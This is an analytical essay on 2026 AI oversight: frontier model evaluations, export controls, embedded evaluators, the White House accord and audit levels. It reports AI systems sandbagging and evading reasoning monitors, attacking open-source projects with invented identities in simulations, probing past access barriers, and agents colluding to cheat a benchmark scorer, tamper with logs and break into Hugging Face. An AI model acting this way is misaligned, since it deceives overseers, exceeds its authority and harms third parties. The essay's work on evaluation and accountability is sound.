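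The evidence is weaker here, because OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one experiment, researchers told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. Monitors that could also see the model's actions were much better at catching sabotage, but a deliberately wrong answer looks much like an honest mistake. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that was secretly underperforming.

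This also affects the ratings, because a model that does badly on purpose could get a falsely low score, though not a falsely Critical one. OpenAI rated Astra below High in AI self-improvement. Astra hid its abilities only when researchers told it to, so there is no particular reason to think that this rating is wrong. But OpenAI has less protection against such an error than it had with the previous model. The company says it will not accept further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it doesn't say what the limit is.

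There is also some doubt about whether OpenAI followed its rule to halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI spoke of slowing down, which was consistent with the rule because it had not yet confirmed the rating. The post that later confirmed the rating also described the safeguards such a model needs and concluded that Astra's were sufficient. The rule never requires a halt if a company confirms the rating and specifies adequate safeguards at the same time. OpenAI had held back a good deal of work on Astra by then, so this is more a criticism of the rule than of the company's conduct.

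### What outsiders saw before the release

Several outside organisations tested Astra before its release, and some had far better access than the public would get. SecureBio, for example, received a helpful-only version. But the testers had very little time. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days and could run tests in large numbers on only two of them.

Apollo's results show why the lack of time matters. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41 per cent of samples at one high setting and 51 per cent at the highest. Apollo concluded that, with so much awareness and so little time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. To its credit, OpenAI printed this in the system card,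 but it published the card on the day the release began.

The UK's AI Security Institute also ran short of time. It found that Astra could solve, without writing out any reasoning, mathematics problems estimated to take a person about 31 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was under 4 minutes. This is worrying because a monitor can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write down. The institute cautioned, however, that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. It couldn't complete its tests of longer tasks, so it made no claim about whether Astra would evade a monitor in practice.

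None of these organisations could have refused the release.

### The UK institute's simulated attacks

The most striking outside finding came from another of the UK institute's tests, which checked whether Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack without being asked. In such an attack, an attacker slips malicious code into a project to reach everyone who uses it. Earlier in 2026, some models had attacked real open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to.

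The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. The environment was a simulation in which other AI models produced the responses to Astra's actions, so Astra could not reach any real system. Astra was supposed to keep working on the assigned target, but in 60 of 499 runs it attacked open-source projects outside the exercise. It wrote malicious code, invented identities to deceive the maintainers and sometimes made honest contributions first to win their trust. When the institute stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside projects in only 2 of 500 runs.

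The institute published its own findings on 28 September. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters for hacking requests were off. Astra's rate is well above the 12 per cent that OpenAI had reported, presumably because the institute changed the set-up or counted a different set of runs. The institute had said that follow-up experiments were under way.

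OpenAI had run a similar test and got the opposite ranking. It gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier target nearby that they were not supposed to touch. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target 55 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. Perhaps Astra is better at finishing a long and complicated attack, so it succeeds in the British test where its predecessor gives up or fails. Or perhaps it learned in training to avoid one kind of cheating without learning to respect boundaries in general. Whatever the explanation, the conflicting results are a good argument for letting outsiders design their own tests, because anyone who had seen only OpenAI's result would have thought this problem nearly solved.

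The British result also has an important weakness, because Astra often considered that the environment might be fake and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was fake, the test shows much less about how it would behave in the real world. But the institute noted that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of the environment as simulated before attacking targets outside their task. A model that is willing to attack whenever it believes it is in a simulation is dangerous if that belief is sometimes wrong.

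The institute's report appeared 25 days after Astra's rollout began, so it could only inform later decisions. OpenAI had already published the figure of 60 in 499 in the system card, but the card did not compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. That comparison bears directly on OpenAI's claim that Astra was its most aligned model. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the card to stress that a test without failures doesn't show that a model will behave reliably elsewhere.

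### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved it after its own alignment tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. The UK institute had looked for the same general kind of fault in Astra.

OpenAI again wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. This time it decided against its own commercial interest, at least in the short run, by shelving a model it had planned to sell within weeks. Nobody is known to have forced it to do so, and it is unclear whether any outside tester saw the model beforehand.

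It's hard for outsiders to learn much from the decision, because they can't see how bad the results were. A model that is never released may get no system card and leave almost no public record. In one of OpenAI's tests, the original Astra met a barrier, such as an "access denied" message, and looked for a way round it in 19 per cent of runs, although the stakes were mostly low. OpenAI considered Astra acceptable and GPT-6.1 Astra unacceptable, so its threshold must lie somewhere between them. If it published that threshold, outsiders could check whether it applied the same one to the next model.

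Shelving a release also leaves open what happens inside the company, where the model could in principle still help to build its successor.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, alongside Mythos 5, a more powerful model that it controlled more tightly. It made the decision under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which has no threshold for hacking. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, with immediate effect, to cut off access to both models for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) notes that the order covered even Anthropic's non-citizen staff.

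The government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Both points come from a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, which describes the order as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

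Export controls restrict who may receive a technology. American law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which is probably why the order could cover Anthropic's foreign employees. The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Mitchell (2026) explains in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

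The order did not fit the problem well. If a jailbreak made Fable 5 dangerous, it was dangerous in the hands of American criminals too. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, millions of Americans would have kept access to a model that the government considered unsafe. The Commerce Department presumably used export controls because it already had them and could act within days, whereas Congress had given no one a general power to suspend an AI model.

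On 26 June, the department approved Mythos 5 for a limited group of American organisations, and on 30 June, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned to users the next day. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the change. According to American Companies' *Trump administration lifts export controls on Anthropic Claude*, a less established source than the others, Anthropic by then had a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of tests. The suspension therefore most likely ended because Anthropic had fixed the weakness that led to it.

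The standard the government applied is much less clear. It can't have required a model to have no jailbreaks, because OpenAI, for one, thinks some probably exist for any model of this kind. The government must have thought that this one was unusually serious, or that Fable 5 was unusually capable, but a developer reading about the case would not know how serious a jailbreak has to be for a model to fail that standard. Anthropic had an agreement that let part of the Commerce Department test its models before release. If officials tested Fable 5 before the launch, they either missed the weakness or did not act on it until the model was on sale.

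### Testing by the British and American governments

The UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it tests one before release only when the developer agrees. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also works through agreements with developers. Its first were with Anthropic and OpenAI. TokenFeed's *The government gets early access to AI* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since signed too.

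Developers have given CAISI some models with weakened safeguards. Testers can learn more about what a model can do from these versions, but each copy or connection outside the developer's normal controls gives attackers another chance to steal or tamper with a dangerous model. OpenAI said in August that it would recommend security measures to outside testers for the riskiest work.

The time outside reviewers get before a release depends mostly on the developer, and ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Early access doesn't always include a full test before release. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) describes how CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, to understand how the system worked. CAISI tried to break into the system only after its public release, and found new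 vulnerabilities.

The results go to the developer, which can fix the faults, delay the release or release the model as planned. The developer also decides what to include in its system card, though the UK institute can publish its own account, as it did with Astra. OpenAI had promised in August to test Astra with "relevant government agencies", but the main part of the system card names only the UK institute. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI also tested Astra and kept the results confidential, which would be reasonable if they described ways to attack real systems.

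The US government also has a framework for evaluating models' hacking abilities. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists it among the voluntary safeguards that the administration has largely favoured. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed bills to make evaluation before release compulsory, but none has become law. Legally, then, an American developer can decline a government test and release its model anyway.

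The Fable 5 case makes that choice less free than it looks. CAISI is part of the same department that issued the export order, so a developer that turns the testers away has to consider what the department might do after the launch. The government can also ask a developer to limit a release. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that it had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Such a request is hard to refuse when a competitor has just lost its best model for 18 days.

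This pressure may well get developers to cooperate more than the voluntary agreements alone would. But the pressure depends on what officials choose to do, and developers can't predict that from any published rule. The government could perhaps have stopped Astra the way it stopped Fable 5. It doesn't appear to have tried, even though OpenAI had publicly rated the model Critical for hacking.

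## Evaluators inside the companies and the White House accord

The organisations that tested Astra before its release had a few days with the model and saw little of the company that built it. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. They can read internal records, question staff and follow a model through training, so they may find problems that tests of the finished product would miss. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic has largely done so, but OpenAI's agreements give outsiders much less than its chief executive promised.

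No law required either promise. Both followed an investigation at OpenAI that gave the public its first detailed outside account of a serious AI incident.

### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let three outsiders study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research but was under contract to METR. OpenAI first gave them two days and then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that they took no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI could redact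 the report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

They had far more material than three people could read in that time, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability. Greenblatt complained afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Using AI to investigate misbehaviour by AI is also awkward. One investigator wrote, in a thread archived by the newsletter The Code, that the team had no strong reason to believe its AI assistants would try to undermine the work. That may well be true of these assistants, but future investigators will need better grounds for trusting theirs if models become more inclined to protect one another.

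In a summary with the same title as the report, Greenblatt (2026) explains that about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), communicated through a message board that nobody had authorised. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on every task in ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. They then spent days trying to get the test's scorer to accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. Agence France-Presse reported in *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026) that nearly 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR judged that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers.

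Nobody outside OpenAI could have reached that last conclusion from the damage alone. Hugging Face could see what the agents did to its servers, but only OpenAI held the agents' messages and written reasoning. Those records let the investigators examine whether the agents knew their actions were unwanted, how they reasoned about helping each other and what deception they used. The answers affect what a developer should do next, because an agent that misunderstands its instructions needs clearer ones, while one that understands them and carries on needs different training or much tighter control.

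OpenAI set an important limit by defining the incident as the period from 7 to 13 July. The investigators also had much less time than METR thinks a full inquiry needs. In July, before the report, METR had proposed how outsiders should investigate such events. According to The Decoder, the proposal includes two groups of questions. The first covers what happened, including which safeguards were on, whether copies of a model colluded and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. The second covers root causes, including whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning had rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

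The August report is mainly about the first group, as its title indicates. It is good evidence of what the agents did, but judging whether OpenAI has fixed the underlying problem requires answers to the second group. More time would help only up to a point. Greenblatt admitted that researchers lack good ways to understand what large numbers of agents are doing together, and access to records doesn't solve that problem.

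### Anthropic's promise

The break-in was one of two reasons Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave for wanting to slow the industry down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could do catastrophic damage, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and safety work could fail to keep up.

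Amodei used "pacing" to mean improving models slowly enough for companies to make them safe and for outsiders to confirm it. He did not propose to stop training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes even one or two more years could greatly reduce the danger.

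His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need government help to do this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other companies.

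It makes sense to put evaluators first, because a company that slows down loses ground to any rival that only pretends to, and nobody has much reason to trust a shared limit until somebody can check it. Amodei gave the evaluators three jobs: to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess whether its models and training methods are sound. The first job depends on what the company has committed to. An evaluator can confirm that Anthropic follows its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, but can't hold the company to a general promise to pause, because the policy no longer contains one.

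### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic explained on 15 October how it was carrying out the first step. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and its models' architecture from them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company worries details of the architecture could leak, since the evaluators may also work for other developers. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after an internal check, when they are important to an assessment. It encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to a colleague who works on alignment.

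METR's publication rights are fairly strong. Anthropic cannot veto its findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. The six remain METR employees and answer to METR. They have signed binding agreements and may not share their work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. That rule protects the company's secrets but means fewer people can catch the team's mistakes.

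Anthropic did not offer all of this at once. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly asked developers for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of redactions and access limits. METR says in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that its report will describe the scope of its work and what it could not see. An evaluator with a strong reputation can apparently negotiate better terms, at least when the company has already made a public promise.

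Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they may dispute. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face.

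SecureBio's position is unfortunate because it reviews a subject on which Anthropic's judgement is especially hard to check. Its review could in principle address the kind of evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 5.5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but Anthropic could stop it from publishing its findings. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

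### The report on Anthropic's pace

Another METR project shows how redactions can affect a report. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR used Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff to study how fast the company's models were improving. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this work began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with considerable uncertainty. METR put little weight on informal polls in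 which employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, because employees had answered without much thought and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for these conclusions. METR conceded that readers therefore have to trust its judgement more than they should. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted the point but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that concern METR. This is a serious argument, but a company could make it about nearly any evidence of rapid progress, and outsiders can't tell how much of the removed material would have helped a competitor.

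The finding matters because, under Anthropic's own rules, a doubling in the pace of AI progress can put the company past its automated-research threshold. The estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed it, because METR measured one company's results on tasks that are easy to check and warned that its index might exaggerate the real improvement. McCandlish said that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stands against the policy. Anthropic itself will decide whether it has crossed the threshold, and if it decides that it has, its conditional promises to delay become relevant.

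### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's pledge on the day it appeared and also spoke of employee-like access. OpenAI already had some experience of this, as METR and Redwood Research had each placed one researcher inside the company from 21 July to 11 August to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site and kept their devices on the premises. The company received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose what it redacted.

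On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which differ a good deal from one another.

Apollo Research has the most detailed terms. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether its models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists the four claims Apollo plans to assess: that training did not encourage such subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. This is a sensible way to divide the problem. No outside tester could check the third claim through the public product, because it concerns past events inside the company.

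Apollo will see code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may interview. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This right is valuable because readers could learn something from a series of refusals even if they never learned the facts.

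METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. They have provisionally agreed to a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but have not agreed on its scope.

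Transluce has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough and broad enough. It cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. A follow-up of about eight weeks would examine how test results influence decisions to release a model, arguably the most important question in any of the four agreements. The follow-up is planned for early 2027 but is only an intention for now.

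Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a firm that helps build a product is badly placed to judge it.

Altman's critics quickly compared these terms with his promise. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees. She said staff help an evaluator find blind spots. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that the company often also approves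 individual members of the assessment teams.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. In its announcement, which ITPro quotes, it wrote that assessors receive some of "the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and monitoring systems.

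The critics are right about the promise. An employee does not usually need the company's confirmation before repeating what a colleague said, and does not leave after six weeks. More seriously, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, though doing so was the first job Amodei gave embedded evaluators. The assessments could still find a good deal. Apollo had three days with Astra before its release and now has four months, with access to training records it didn't have then.

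### The October dismissals

The agreements came a few weeks after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside evaluators.

According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated reason was that the three had inappropriately shared information during an outside collaboration on safety. The researchers have said they fear OpenAI is retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these conversations were necessary, given Altman's public commitment, and said nobody had a good answer. After OpenAI announced its agreements in November, Korbak called Altman's pledge "just an awkward overpromise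 that the company wants to quietly walk back".

Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. The accounts are also compatible, because OpenAI could have had a valid complaint about a breach of confidentiality and still wanted to give evaluators less than Altman had promised.

Even if the dismissals were justified, they may make the remaining staff more cautious. Evaluators depend on employees to volunteer information, such as that somebody dropped a test or a manager ignored a warning. An employee who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outsiders has good reason to say only what is on the agreed list. OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an assessor. Granting METR's request for private interviews would also help, although the interviews would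 be less private if the company chose whom METR spoke to.

### How much an auditor has to see

How much access outside evaluators need depends on the conclusion they are meant to support. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that there is no common way to describe how much access these evaluators get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues), a paper from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to address a similar problem. At higher levels, the auditor has seen more and can be more confident in the conclusion.

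| Level | What the auditor sees | A conclusion this supports | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of one system for a few weeks, with safeguards on and off, plus some internal documents | In three weeks of testing, there was no sign that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out, practices that differ from the documents, anything the company hides |
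| 2, moderate | Key systems for months, full safety cases, samples of training logs, records of decisions and incidents, staff in several departments | The company's tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in parts nobody sampled, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | All models including their inner workings, training data, internal messages about safety, any process or decision, over several years | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
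| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records and hardware, with surprise inspections by several separate teams | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The levels differ mainly in how much auditors trust the company. At level 1, auditors mostly take the company's word. At level 2, they rely on direct evidence but assume that nobody is deceiving them. Only levels 3 and 4 are meant to catch deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues had something like a treaty between the United States and China in mind for level 4. They thought level 2 was achievable in 2026 and considered level 3 very difficult currently.

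METR's position at Anthropic seems to be around level 2, with some features of level 3. The six evaluators can see much of how the company works, but they can't freely examine its model architecture. OpenAI's assessors may reach a similar depth on the questions they have agreed with the company. But the levels describe confidence in a whole company, and the November assessments don't cover all of OpenAI.

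The paper explains well why this matters. An auditor can be right about one system and still mislead people about the company, for example by examining the flagship product but not a riskier internal model. METR's assessment of a single training run carries this risk, however well METR does it. Parts that are safe on their own can also be dangerous together. The Hugging Face break-in is an extreme case, because each agent was in a separate sandbox and testing any one agent alone would not have shown what 1,200 could do through a message board.

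At level 3, a separate body would receive the auditors' unredacted reports and could inspect the audit. This would largely solve the problem with METR's report on Anthropic's pace. Anthropic could keep its secrets from competitors, and the public would no longer have to rely on METR alone for assurance that the hidden evidence supports the conclusion. Neither Anthropic's programme nor OpenAI's appears to include such a body.

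### Money and people

METR is funded by donations, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports, which makes it more independent than most organisations that do this work. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. If a company withdrew METR's free access to its models, METR would stay solvent but might be unable to do much of its work.

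Other evaluators have closer financial ties. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, which OpenAI published in November 2025, describes its general approach to third-party assessments. According to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, assessors receive either money or subsidised computing, and neither depends on favourable results. That rule is necessary, but an assessor who hopes for another contract may still hesitate to write a damaging report. Thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the assessor Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that money is not Goodfire's only motive, but a possible buyer is still an odd client for an independent assessor.

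Anthropic says that its evaluators must own no part of the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that gains a reputation for being difficult might not be asked back. Brundage and colleagues want stricter rules as the level of assurance rises. At level 2, they call for published terms of engagement, a waiting period for people who move between auditor and company, and auditors with several sources of income. From level 3, they would also require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

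Funding for audits may be easier to find than people to do them. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 2 audit costs $1 million or more and that the higher levels cost several million dollars a year, which is very little for companies of this size. But the same few evaluators appear repeatedly. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, SecureBio has tested models for both, and Apollo tested Astra before becoming one of OpenAI's assessors. With so few organisations able to do the work, a developer can't easily replace one that has grown too friendly, and an error in one organisation's methods could affect the assessment of several companies.

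Overlap also makes the companies more secretive, since the same people may see a competitor's plans the next month. Their concern about leaks has some basis. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. It believes no one accessed sensitive information, but an organisation that holds several developers' secrets will attract more capable thieves.

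Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity company Suzu Labs welcomed Anthropic's programme but said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic and Amodei compare embedded evaluators with the examiners that banking regulators station inside large banks. Krell pointed out that a large bank has whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. He argued that six people with employee-level access would spend most of their time keeping up with what employees produce.

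This seems right as an objection to calling the arrangement an audit of the company. It is a weaker objection to having the six there at all, because three people found out a great deal at OpenAI in six days. Anthropic admits that the comparison with banks is imperfect, and the difference in legal power is larger than the difference in numbers. A bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change its conduct, and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave. METR's team has no power to delay a model, and Anthropic could end the arrangement, though it would get some bad publicity.

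### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, two weeks after the pledges, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, the companies are to have internal controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that Trump would also name someone to oversee the accord.

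The design is reasonable in principle. Staff who run the controls may overlook their own mistakes, an outsider can catch some of them, and directors can overrule managers who don't want to hear about them. But the accord is voluntary, and the company decides how strong each of its own layers is. Letting companies choose between an auditor and an evaluator weakens the outside layer further, since a company could hire somebody to test one model and never let anyone examine how the company makes decisions.

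OpenAI has already used the accord in this way, perhaps without meaning to. It said its November agreements supported its commitments under the accord, which it described as an agreement to "independent assessments of our safety controls". By that wording, the four assessments are a fairly good start. Thezvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September, which the assessments fall well short of. A vague promise signed by six companies can thus make it easier for one of them to drop its own more specific promise.

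Trump called the accord morally binding, but it gives nobody a legal right to enforce it. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, might be able to act against a company that misled the public about it. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the commission treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It has long applied this rule to companies that broke promises in their privacy policies, which no law had required them to make. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier order from such a case.

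The easiest case would be a false claim about present facts. If a company told customers that independent auditors had checked its safety controls when nobody had, the commission could probably show deception. A promise about the future is harder to challenge because the commission would have to argue that the company never meant to keep it, or went on advertising it after abandoning it. The commission would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and most people who use a chatbot have probably never heard of embedded evaluators. "Employee-like access" is vague enough for OpenAI to argue about what it meant, and the accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" is vaguer.

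Even a successful case might change little at first, because the commission generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order, and the company faces penalties if it violates that order. Individuals cannot sue under the act, so enforcement depends on whether the commission chooses to bring a case. The threat of a case also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a developer that says nothing about outside evaluators can't mislead anyone about them.

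### A standards body for AI developers

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation funded mainly by the firms it oversees. It writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine them or expel them from the business. Congress requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most changes to its rules.

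A body like this would fill several of the gaps in the accord. All developers would face the same standard, and none could rewrite it alone when it became inconvenient. The body would choose the inspectors, so a developer couldn't pick lenient ones. It could also pay specialists more than a government agency can, and revise its rules faster than Congress can pass a law. Speed matters in this field because a safety framework from April 2025 was out of date by the following summer.

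The industry might end up regulating itself in its own interest. FINRA has the same problem to some extent, but it has thousands of members, and no single firm's fees or opinions count for much. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen frontier developers as members, and the two or three largest would supply most of the money and much of the expertise. If one of them objected to a rule, the body might find it hard to resist.

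FINRA's authority also comes from the law behind it. A brokerage firm can't leave FINRA and keep selling shares to the public, and a government agency can reject FINRA's rules if they are too weak. If AI companies set up a similar body without an act of Congress, a member that disliked a decision could leave. The body would have better standards and inspectors than the accord provides, but it still couldn't stop a developer from releasing a model.

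## The European Union's code of practice and its enforcement

Unlike the White House accord, the AI Act that the European Union adopted in 2024 gives a regulator the power to stop a model. The European Commission can demand documents from a developer, examine its models, fine it and keep a model off the European market. Developers still don't need permission to release a model in the European Union. They assess the risks themselves, decide whether those risks are acceptable and report their reasons to the Commission.

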